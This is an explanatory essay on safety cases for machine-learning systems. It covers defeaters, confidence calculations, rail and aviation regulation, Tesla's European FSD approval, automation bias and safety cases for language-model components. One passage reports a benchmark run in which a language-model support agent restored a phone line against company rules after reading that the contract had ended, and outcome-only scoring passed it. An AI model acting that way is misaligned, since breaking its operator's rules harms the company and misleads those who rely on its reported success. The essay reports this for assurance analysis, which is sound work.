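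Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, which calls for deductive steps wherever possible, requires people to search for defeaters before they accept an argument. The argument's authors must be confident that no credible new information would overturn their conclusion. They record each defeater and how they resolved it, then judge whether the risk from any remaining doubts is acceptable. They estimate probabilities only for arguments that have passed these checks, so a high probability cannot compensate for a missing step.

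*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends bringing in challengers from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. It also proposes that designers start with the defeaters that would most weaken the argument, are likely to be correct, and take little effort to resolve. This order matters because the search for defeaters could continue indefinitely.

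### Checklists, language models and cards

An analyst who searches from memory may overlook whole types of doubt. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for published defeaters to put into a checklist. Many papers contained parts of safety arguments but no defeaters, and the final collection covered only six arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on small drones. Two researchers independently labelled the defeaters, and the team sorted them into seven broad categories. Three of these show the range:

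- Logical fallacies come in 18 kinds. For example, someone may argue that a flight will succeed because the battery is new, although other parts of the drone can fail.
- Contextual defeaters arise when conditions differ from those the designers assumed. A battery may be adequate for a mission unless the wind is stronger than expected.
- Evidence defeaters concern data and tests. A wind forecast may be wrong because the training data for the forecasting model left out local winds around tall buildings.

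Applying the categories still requires judgement. Gohar and colleagues list as a fallacy the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well, but those flights are evidence. If conditions stay the same, they support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 34 flights, with 95% confidence. The mistake is to claim much more than that, as the Nimrod's defenders did.

A language model can propose defeaters without a checklist. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Lutz and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on two arguments that already had human-written defeaters. One argument concerned the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and had 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other concerned a drone's battery, and had six claims and 20 defeaters. The researchers told the model to act as an expert safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time,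 without examples or further information about the system. Two of them then compared its answers with the human-written defeaters.

In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 altogether, or about 14%. When asked for more ideas about the battery, it produced five plausible defeaters that the team had overlooked, including one about outside interference, such as birds attacking the drone. It also produced far-fetched ones, such as doubts about budgets. Gohar, Lutz and colleagues do not report what share of its suggestions were useless, although that largely determines how much time an analyst would save.

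The model tended to miss defeaters that question an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider described what happens when a 10 MHz signal disappears. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one could give a false reading, but the model did not. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and current models would probably do better. Designers should still check for this weakness before they rely on a newer model, because people also tend to miss unstated assumptions, such as the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

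Finding a defeater achieves nothing if nobody follows it up. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, therefore propose a standard record for each one. From 46 papers and their own experience, they derived 16 things that a record should contain and arranged them under six headings. A card for the shuttle's winter sun problem might read as follows:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Low sun may hide people from the camera. An outside reviewer noticed that all the test crossings took place in summer. |
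| Who | The reviewer, a specialist in cameras |
| When | During review of software version 3, before use in winter |
| Where | The east-facing part of the loop road, and the camera unit |
| Why | The argument assumes that summer and winter crossings are alike. A miss could kill someone. |
| How | No driving in the hour after sunrise until winter trials are complete. Look at this again after any change of camera. Remaining risk: reflections from wet roads. |

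Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two systems but have not yet tested them with users. With a card, the Nimrod team would have had to give a reason for rating H73 "Tolerable", and a reviewer could have challenged it. But the team did not carefully read the reports it already had, which marked the hazard as open. A card could be ignored in the same way unless someone has the authority to ground the aircraft while a serious card is unresolved.

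### Putting a number on confidence

An approver who has read an argument and its remaining defeaters still has to decide whether they leave too much doubt. Some researchers try to calculate the answer. They assign a probability to each part of the argument and combine the results. If all *n* parts must be true and their probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the confidence in the conclusion is at least

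1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)].

Adding up the doubts about each part of an argument and subtracting the total from 1 gives a lower limit on confidence in the whole, which holds even if the doubts are linked. Multiplying the parts' probabilities gives a slightly higher figure but requires the parts to be independent.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both methods to a seven-part fragment of an argument. For confidence in the conclusion to reach 95%, confidence in each part must be about 99.3%. Adding seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of 4.9%, and multiplying the seven confidences gives nearly the same result. An argument with 100 parts would need 99.95% confidence in each. Few experts can distinguish 99.3% from 99.95% when they judge, for example, whether a set of training images is representative.

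A single probability also hides how much evidence is behind it. An expert who knows nothing about a claim may say 50%, and so may one who has seen 500 results for it and 500 against. Subjective logic separates these two cases by dividing an opinion into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour of a claim and *s* against,

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

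Suppose the shuttle passes 18 test crossings in the rain without a miss. The opinion is then 0.90 belief, no disbelief and 0.10 uncertainty. With one miss among the 18, it would be 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10.

Experts also need to give an opinion on the inference from these tests to the claim. If they give it 0.95 belief and 0.05 uncertainty, and treat the claim as unsupported without the tests, belief in the claim is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and uncertainty rises to about 0.14.

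*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to a whole diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Its example has three pieces of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and each inference has a belief of 0.95. The top claim ends with 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim would be only 0.86, because every inference adds some doubt. Designers can find weak links by changing one opinion at a time and seeing which has the largest effect on the top claim.

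### Updating the number on the road

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) continue the calculation while the system is operating. Their example is a traffic cone detector, which a car needs in construction zones. In design tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives 0.956 belief, 0.043 disbelief and 0.001 uncertainty. They then add some uncertainty because the test data may be poor.

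During a drive, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method then updates the opinion in two steps:

1. It adds the new observations to the old ones, which reduces the uncertainty.
2. If there were violations, it also moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief that the ten frames produced on their own.

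Suppose the opinion starts at 0.90 belief and 0.10 uncertainty, as it would after 18 good observations. Ten clean frames raise the belief to 28/30, or 0.93. If one of the ten frames is a violation, adding the observations leaves the belief at 27/30, or 0.90. The ten frames on their own give a disbelief of 1/12, so the penalty moves a twelfth of the belief, or 0.075, to disbelief, which lowers the belief to about 0.83.

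Bayesian inference would only do the equivalent of the first step. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add the penalty so that confidence falls quickly after a warning and recovers slowly, as it did in simulated drives. In a short drive at night, the method's output indicated that it still had too few observations, which is also useful to know.

The result works better as an alarm than as a probability. A company could, for example, stop using the detector in construction zones when disbelief passes a set level. The main obstacle is finding out which cones the detector missed. A simulator supplies this, but a real car has no list of the cones around it. Its maker would need another sensor, a later check by people, or an indirect sign such as cones that vanish between frames. The method also treats each group of ten frames as independent, although a cone hidden in one group is often still hidden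 in the next.

### Precise answers to the wrong question

In a NASA report, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results. The inventors usually showed that their method produced a plausible number in one example, instead of testing it in experiments or on past cases. Graydon and Holloway built cases in which the methods gave implausible answers. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system may enter service.

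For the cone detector, the formula gives a belief of 0.956, almost exactly the share of cones that the detector found, regardless of the detection rate the claim requires. If the detector must find at least 90% of cones, the test results make the claim almost certainly true. If it must find at least 99%, they make the claim almost certainly false, because a detector that finds 99% would have missed about 24 cones, and this one missed 106. Designers can avoid this mistake by calculating the probability that the detection rate exceeds the required level, as the Bayesian failure estimates do.

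The choice of formula can also hide a serious doubt. Suppose engineers have controlled 99 of a machine's 100 hazards but have done nothing about the last one, which is likely to kill someone. A formula that averages confidence over the hazards gives 99%, while one that requires every hazard to be under control gives close to zero. Either formula may look reasonable in an example where all the hazards are controlled about equally well.

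Defenders reply that estimating the numbers is worthwhile even if the total is unreliable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that the process can improve an argument, since people notice gaps when they have to justify a figure. That is a good reason for designers to do the calculation, but it does not justify an approver accepting a machine because its total came to 96% when the required minimum was 95%.

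### When a second line of evidence helps

Since a long chain of claims needs near-certainty in every part, designers may prefer to support an important claim with two separate arguments. The second argument adds less if it shares assumptions with the first. Suppose test results leave a 5% doubt about the shuttle's detector. Four percentage points reflect the chance that people labelled the test images wrongly, and one reflects the chance that the detector was lucky. More tests with the same labels can remove at most the one point. Trials in which a lidar independently records everyone in the road could remove most of the other four.

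Counting the same evidence twice creates false confidence. If designers calculate two measures from the same 18 rainy crossings and combine them as if they were independent, the 18 crossings count as 36 in subjective logic. Belief rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and uncertainty halves, although there is no new evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is often linked in practice, for example when several measures come from one data set, but they leave a systematic treatment to future work.

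Bev Littlewood and David Wright mathematically studied the benefit of supporting a safety claim with more than one line of argument in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). They modelled a simplified safety system, using one line of argument from statistical testing and another from verification. In a plausible example, adding the second line cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they found cases in which adding an entirely favourable second line lowered confidence in the claim.

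An invented example shows how this can happen. The claim is that the shuttle's detector misses at most one person in 1,000, and an assessor is already 95% confident in that claim from development evidence. The designers then present a log of 3,000 crossings without a miss. A detector exactly at the limit would have only about a 5% chance of producing that record, and one that misses one person in 100 would have almost no chance. But if the log is broken and never records misses, it will look perfect however bad the detector is. The assessor also thinks a team that built a bad detector is more likely to have built a bad log.

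| Situation | Probability before the log | Chance of a log with no misses | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector at the limit, log works | 93% | 5% | 4.65% |
| Detector at the limit, log broken | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Detector misses one in 100, log works | 2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Detector misses one in 100, log broken | 3% | 100% | 3% |

The products add up to 9.65%, and the two situations with an adequate detector account for 6.65 percentage points of that. The assessor's confidence that the detector is adequate therefore falls from 95% to 6.65/9.65, or about 69%. It falls because the perfect log makes it much more likely that the log is broken, and a broken log makes it more likely that the detector is inadequate.

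Littlewood and Wright did not say how often this happens when experts judge real systems. It can happen only when a result is surprisingly good and a hidden fault would explain it. Designers can guard against it by first testing the source of the evidence. If they stage some misses and the log records every one, they can rule out a broken log, and the same 3,000 clean crossings then raise the assessor's confidence to almost 100%.

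## What designers, approvers and users accept

Designers, approvers and users rarely judge the same evidence. Designers see the raw results, approvers see what the designers submit, and users see a product name, a manual and perhaps an accuracy figure. The differences matter most when the safety argument relies on a person to correct the component's mistakes, as it does for Tesla's driver assistance system in Europe.

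### Designing a train around its safety argument

A safety argument is most useful to designers before there is anything to test, because the design is still easy to change. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) recommend writing the safety case during development and using it to make design decisions. Their example is a driverless train on an ordinary railway line, which needs neural networks to detect obstacles. The train must recognise dangerous objects and people in its path, as well as people close enough for its slipstream to pull them in, and it must not brake hard without good reason.

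Designers first need a target for how often the train may miss an obstacle. European railway rules offer three ways to set one:

- They can follow an accepted code of practice, but none exists for safety-critical machine learning.
- They can estimate the risk from the frequency and severity of accidents. The research project safe.trAIn arrived at a failure probability per demand of 1% in this way.
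- They can compare the train with a similar system already in use. Driverless metros run on protected tracks, so the obvious comparison is a human train driver.

Comparing the network with human drivers could give a much lower target. Thomas and Conrad cite a study of railway accidents which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. A driverless train that matched them could hit the obstacle in 70% of such encounters. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1%, since a train often cannot stop in time even if its driver reacts at once. But the choice of target largely determines how good the network has to be. Thomas and Conrad point out that a lower target would make the technology more viable, if authorities and the public accepted it. Designers therefore have a reason to prefer the lower target, so an approver should ask whether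 they chose their target before or after they saw what the network could do.

The argument also affects the choice of sensors. In an invented example, a train travelling at 100 km/h takes one second to react and then slows by 0.8 m/s every second, so it needs about 510 m to stop. If the planned camera can recognise a person only up to 200 m away, the argument fails before anyone has trained a network. The designers can add a sensor with a longer range, limit the train to about 60 km/h, or fence the track.

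Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the operating domain into many small, precisely described parts, such as a person beside a curved track at dusk in the rain. The designers check that the training data cover each part, then test the network on each. They learn which images to collect, but the testing is extensive. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses no more than one in 100 in each of 200 parts, they would need about 60,000 tests without a miss.

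Even with all this work, Thomas and Conrad expect a single network to reach only a low level of assurance, too low for most safety-critical uses. Designers therefore have to plan a fallback from the start. On a railway, one option is to compare the network's output with maps and the train's known position. The safety case helps designers choose between options because it shows which doubt each would remove. This advice is sensible, but it comes from a survey of research rather than a finished train, so how much it improves designs is still unclear.

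### Arguments, objectives and tests

Approvers have no common standard for neural networks. The main rules and standards for aircraft and cars differ in what they require and who checks compliance.

| Rule or standard | Status | What the maker has to provide | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper on machine learning | Provisional guidance | Evidence for a list of objectives | EASA |
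| EASA's Notice 2025-07 | Proposal | Evidence for more detailed specifications based on such objectives | Aviation authorities |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard, long in draft | Evidence that development followed a defined process | Aviation authorities, where they accept the standard |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Law for fully automated vehicles | A safety concept, a safety management system and test results | A national approval authority, which also runs tests |
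| UN regulation on automated driving | International rules | A safety case, test results and reports from service | An approval authority |
| British safety principles | Draft, under an act of 2024 | Evidence that the car is at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver | The government |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | A safety case that covers a long list of topics | An independent assessor |
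| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | A safety argument for the AI parts of a road vehicle | The maker and any assessor it appoints |

The UN regulation, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly require an argument, while aviation authorities work mainly from objectives. For example, EASA's "learning assurance" is evidence about how developers managed the data, trained the model and verified it, steps much like the stages of AMLAS. EASA's concept paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems. It is not definitive guidance, though EASA can apply it to individual projects until formal rules exist. The industry standard, ED-324, was planned for the end of 2024, but according to Thomas and Conrad it had still not appeared in January 2025.

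Objectives are easier to check than arguments because an assessor can go through them one by one. But a developer can meet every objective on data and training without anyone knowing how often the network will fail. Tests by the authority provide direct evidence, but never enough. EU Regulation 2022/1426 mentions an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. It would take about 30 million hours of testing without a death to support that limit by testing alone, so an approver who applies it has to rely mostly on argument, whatever form the rules take.

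### Tesla's exemption from the rules

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes on most kinds of road while the driver watches. It breaks several provisions of UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Tesla requested five exemptions in *Article 39*, an online collection of its evidence. It wanted the system to be allowed to start manoeuvres without prompting the driver to hold the wheel, on motorways and on other roads, even just after warning the driver to pay attention. It also wanted the system to be allowed to corner more sharply and to exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

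European law allows such exemptions in four steps:

1. The maker shows a national authority that the new technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. The Dutch authority, RDW, accepted Tesla's case and approved the system provisionally on 10 April 2026.
2. Other member states may recognise that approval on their own territory. Twelve had done so by early December, according to Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.
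3. A committee of all member states votes on approval for the whole European Union. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the population.
4. If the committee approves, Tesla can use the system throughout the Union. If it rejects the application, the national approvals lapse after six months. RDW has said that the Dutch exemption stays valid if there is no majority, which may refer to a deadlock and not to a formal rejection.

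The procedure has precedents. Ford used it for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Tesla's system can be used much more widely, in cities and on country roads as well.

### What the evidence supports

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work. The authority carried out over 1,000 test runs, and testing on tracks and public roads took more than 3,000 hours. It also compared data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe using the system against data from recent Teslas without it. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed the statistics.

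Tesla's largest study covers nearly 2 billion miles in North America in 2025. Cars using the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather or time of day, so the difference may arise because drivers use the system when driving is easier. RDW adds that the European software differs from the American version and that the two are not comparable. The study therefore supports the European application only indirectly.

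The European record is much shorter. Tesla's engineering drivers covered 993,940 miles with the system, although another part of the same document gives the figure as 793,000. They had no collisions that Tesla attributes to the system, but the same programme's drivers had none in about 2 million miles of driving by hand either. At the rates in Tesla's North American data, ordinary owners driving by hand would have had only about 0.4 major collisions over the distance driven with the system, and a 65% chance of none. The record can therefore rule out only collision rates at least about seven times that of ordinary owners driving by hand.

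Tesla also repeatedly drove difficult routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. It divided each route into hundreds of tests, such as handling a roundabout or a pedestrian crossing. The system passed a test if the safety driver did not have to take over to keep the car safe or legal.

| Situation | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 47,474 | 161 | 0.3% |
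| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 1.1% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 2.5% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 7.1% |
| All 24 types of situation | 233,021 | 2,267 | 1.0% |

Tesla reports a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. But over 611 trips of about an hour each, the cars averaged almost four failures per trip, or one every 10 km. Some interventions may have been counted twice, for example at a junction with a traffic light, and the routes were deliberately hard. Even so, the results show only that a trained driver who regularly intervenes can keep the car safe, not that an ordinary owner would.

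Tesla argues that judging the system only by how well it performs manoeuvres would misrepresent its safety design, which also includes the driver, driver monitoring, warnings and education. This is a legitimate argument, and RDW's has the same structure. RDW concluded in June that "continuous and strict monitoring" of the driver makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance, having called it safer in April. But if the driver is part of the safety mechanism, the argument needs evidence about ordinary drivers.

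In early use in the Netherlands, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km with the system by June without any "relevant incidents", according to RDW. At North American rates, and on the same mix of roads, cars using the system would have had about three major collisions over that distance, and Teslas driven manually about six. The Dutch record is encouraging if "relevant incidents" include every major collision, but RDW's explanation does not define the term.

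### Doubts from other authorities

Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, published unusually detailed concerns. It took a positive view of the system overall, and found that it often makes safer decisions than a human driver. But it noted that the driver's supervision is the main protection against errors, and asked whether drivers can really provide it on Finnish roads:

- A driver whose hands are off the wheel first has to take hold of it, possibly while it is turning, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel.
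- The car may suddenly become unstable on ice.
- The system overtakes on two-way roads where bends and hills block the cameras' view.
- Drivers could set it to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, also questioned the benefits. Its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points to a lack of convincing evidence that assisted driving adds safety beyond already compulsory features such as automatic emergency braking. ETSC (2026) also reports that the Danish motoring association found a serious error in the system's behaviour, although the Danish authority recognised the Dutch approval.

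Some of these objections led to changes. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla cut the permitted margin above the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and that RDW approved the change in November. According to Jakobi, the margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, drivers have to hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and warnings about inattention come earlier. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The new restrictions make the system safer, and RDW had not required them in April, which is a strong argument for review by more than one authority.

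The committee may vote on 15 December 2026. Germany's transport minister backed quick approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). France, an early critic, announced on 4 December that it would vote yes, and asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). The European Commission has written that everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary before approval, so the member states may vote on a system that differs again from the one RDW tested.

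### An argument that outsiders cannot read

RDW has published how much testing it did, but not its pass criteria or results. It told Reuters that publishing them would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026, *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*). Emails show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024, but RDW says the decision was its own. Six other European regulators, including those of Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to release test data, according to a Chinese account of the same story, 凤凰网's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026). It quotes Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, who thinks the tests and analysis should be public.

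People routinely accept arguments they have not read. Few passengers have seen an aircraft's certification file, but passengers have good reason to trust it if competent, independent people have examined it and would have objected to serious faults. Outsiders have less reason to trust the Dutch approval. A Reuters investigation, published in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), found that Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's review less intensive and had some success in setting its methods. Five experts on automated vehicle regulation who read the emails raised concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not affect its independence.

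Seven traffic-safety researchers also examined Tesla's methods for Reuters. They found the European mileage too small to compare crash rates, and they criticised the measures Tesla used in place of crashes, such as honking and indicator use. All seven said Tesla's study provides no evidence that the system prevents deaths. RDW says it did not rely solely on the company's data, but outsiders cannot check whether its own tests were adequate.

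The vote of 27 states does not fully solve this problem, because Reuters found that other regulators rely heavily on the Dutch research, and a mistake in it could mislead many of them at once. Finland's questions and France's plan to run its own tests are more valuable as independent checks than another country's recognition of the same file.

Trade secrets may justify withholding source code or details of the network, but they hardly justify withholding how many times the system failed in RDW's tests, in what situations, and how many failures RDW would have accepted. Tesla has published such figures for its own test routes. If a regulator cannot release them, it can let outside experts read the whole file in confidence and publish their conclusions. The public would then have to trust those experts, but would no longer depend only on the authority that granted the approval and the company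 that wanted it.

### Will the driver catch the mistake?

For human supervision to work, the driver has to notice the system's mistake, realise that the system will not correct it, and act in time. Cameras that watch the driver's eyes help only with noticing the mistake.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself very reliably around a test track for about half an hour. Then a stationary car or a large bag appeared in the lane, and the automation did not respond. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Many had apparently expected the car to deal with it.

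A result like this can undermine a safety argument. The earlier example of a camera unit that brakes for people allowed one miss in 100 emergencies, on the assumption that drivers correct 99% of its misses. If drivers correct only 72%, the limit falls to about one miss in 2,800. The track test staged one surprise per person, so 72% is not a general figure for real traffic. But a supervised system depends on its driver to handle this kind of event, a rare failure after a long period of good driving.

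Tesla's evidence on attention mostly concerns where drivers look. Of 513 million lane changes in North America, 2.5%, or almost 13 million, came within seven seconds after a warning about inattention. This figure does not measure whether the other drivers would have recognised a mistake.

### Explanations and accuracy figures

Doctors usually have more time than drivers, and a system can show them the reasons for its answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether showing the reasons helps in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from descriptions. Some of the AI advice came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, which was a chest X-ray with the areas that had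 influenced the model highlighted.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses, no explanation | Correct diagnoses, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from the biased model, even when they highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis. Without explanations, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. A hospital would therefore lose accuracy overall if more than about one case in five received such biased advice.

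Experience reduces people's reliance on wrong AI advice but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. All groups graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. Training in the use of AI doesn't eliminate the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all received such training. Those given advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given advice without errors.

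An overall accuracy figure cannot solve this problem, because users cannot tell from it which answers are wrong. A doctor who knows that a system finds 87% of cases has no more reason to doubt one negative result than another. A confidence score for each case is more promising. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked non-experts to predict people's incomes and found that such scores helped them to trust a model more when it was likely to be right and less when it was likely to be wrong. But the participants' decisions did not become more accurate, probably because they had little knowledge of their own to use when the model's confidence was low.

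A maker that relies on human supervision should therefore test it like any other safety mechanism, by exposing ordinary users to staged errors and counting how many they catch. To show with 95% confidence that users miss at most one error in 100, the maker would have to test 299 users with one error each, and all of them would have to catch it. If they performed like the drivers on the test track, at least one of the first ten would probably miss the error, and the trial would fail.

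## Components built on general-purpose models

Each component described so far was trained for a single task, but companies now often start from a general-purpose model. A large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, can attempt almost any written request, and a vision-language model also takes images. A company that wants such a model in its product, here called the owner, usually rents it from a supplier and describes the task in written instructions called a prompt. The supplier keeps the training data and decides when the model changes.

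In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They listed ways in which general-purpose models differ from the systems that safety cases were designed for. Four of these differences weaken premises that the familiar safety arguments need.

| What changes | Premise it weakens |
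|---|---|
| The model has no fixed specification | Someone can judge whether each test result is correct |
| People discover its abilities only after training | The hazard analysis covers every way in which the component can cause harm |
| Its answers depend on the wording of the request | The tests resemble real use |
| The supplier can update it without notice | The model in service is the one that passed the tests |

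Using a general-purpose model weakens the argument from development more than any other. An owner who rents a model has little evidence about its data and training, so the safety argument has to rely almost entirely on tests, and a cautious assessor has no basis for a strong prior.

The tests also have to cover more than the model. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) treats the system under assessment as a combination of model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment. A change to any of these may change the system's behaviour. Strictly speaking, then, rewriting one sentence of the prompt creates a new component, and the count of failure-free tests restarts from zero.

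The results are also harder to judge. Huang examined 456 published runs of a benchmark in which a language model acts as a support agent for a phone company. The benchmark checks only the outcome, and it marked 231 runs as failures. A program that compared the agent's steps with the company's rules flagged 160 of the 225 that passed. In one of these, the agent restored a phone line even though it had read that the line's contract had ended. Two further checks flagged another 16 runs. Huang warns that the remaining 49 are not evidence of compliance, since the checks don't cover every requirement.

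The strongest safety argument relies on the system around the model. A simple check can block any command to restore a line whose recorded contract has ended, whichever model issues the command. But the check enforces only that rule, and it can't make the agent perform a skipped step.

### When the supplier changes the model

Unlike Waymo, which knows when its own software changes, the owner of a system built on a rented model may not know when the model changes. For updates the owner does know about, Lee and colleagues propose arguing that the system remains safe because tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version.

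That standard is too lenient when the tests are few. If the old version fails 6 of 200 cases and the new one fails 12, the failure rate has doubled, yet the difference is not statistically significant. A better standard would set the largest acceptable decline in advance and require the tests to rule out anything larger. The owner should also compare each version with the one the approver originally accepted, because small declines can add up.

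### A car that follows instructions

SimLingo is a research system that uses a camera to drive a car in the CARLA simulator. It follows instructions in ordinary language and comments on what it is doing. Following instructions adds a new hazard, because the car may obey when it shouldn't, for example by reversing while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case around this hazard.

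1. They listed five functions, including interpreting camera images, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and considered how each could fail.
2. They combined these failures with nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection, and rated how severe, likely and controllable each resulting hazard would be.
3. They added "safe events", which describe what should happen in each situation when the car follows a safe instruction. An ordinary hazard analysis leaves these out.
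4. They used the results to fill in two reusable argument patterns in Goal Structuring Notation. One argues that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones.

The second pattern is necessary because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues justify it by the need to reach the destination without collecting too many penalty points in the simulator. A stronger reason is that obeying an instruction can prevent harm, as when a passenger sees a child run into the road and shouts "stop".

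Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the scene. "Turn left" is safe on an empty road but may be lethal with a cyclist alongside. Yu and colleagues conclude that someone has to label instructions as safe or dangerous in context, which means the specification is still missing. The safety case lists seeing hazards and rejecting dangerous instructions as separate goals, but a single mistake can defeat both, because a model that overlooks the cyclist has no basis for rejecting the instruction.

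The safety case is more useful as a plan than as proof, because Yu and colleagues report no error rates for accepting or rejecting instructions. Nine situations with two kinds of instruction each make 18 groups. To show with 95% confidence that SimLingo mishandles at most one instruction in 100 in every group, its developers would need to run 5,382 tests without an error. Ten ways of saying "turn left" in the same scene would not count as ten independent tests. Yu and colleagues leave for later work ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions, the inputs that most distinguish a car that takes instructions from other self-driving cars.

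### No worse than two people

Lee and colleagues tried their template on a government pilot for evaluating companies' bids for public contracts. Normally, two officials score each bid independently and settle discrepancies by discussion or with a third person's help. The pilot replaces one official with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which receives the bid and the scoring criteria in its prompt. The potential harm is an unfair or wasteful contract rather than an injury.

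Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the safety case makes a comparative claim. It says that an official working with the model is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two officials. Lee and colleagues define the marginal risk as

*MR* = *R*(AI and human) − *R*(two humans),

where *R* is the risk under each process. The claim holds if *MR* is zero or less. On 200 synthetic bids, they found an inconsistency of 2.8% between the model and the official and 3.0% between two officials, so *MR* was −0.2 percentage points. They concluded that the government can safely adopt the new process.

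Comparing the model with the process it replaces is sensible, for the same reason as comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers. But the conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid in 200. Lee and colleagues do not make clear whether the percentages are shares of bids. If they are, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3.5 points better to 3.1 points worse, so the new process could be twice as inconsistent as the old one.

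A second check in the safety case has a different flaw. Lee and colleagues set a 5% limit on the *difference* between the processes, but compare it with the 2.8% rate itself. As defined, the limit would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%.

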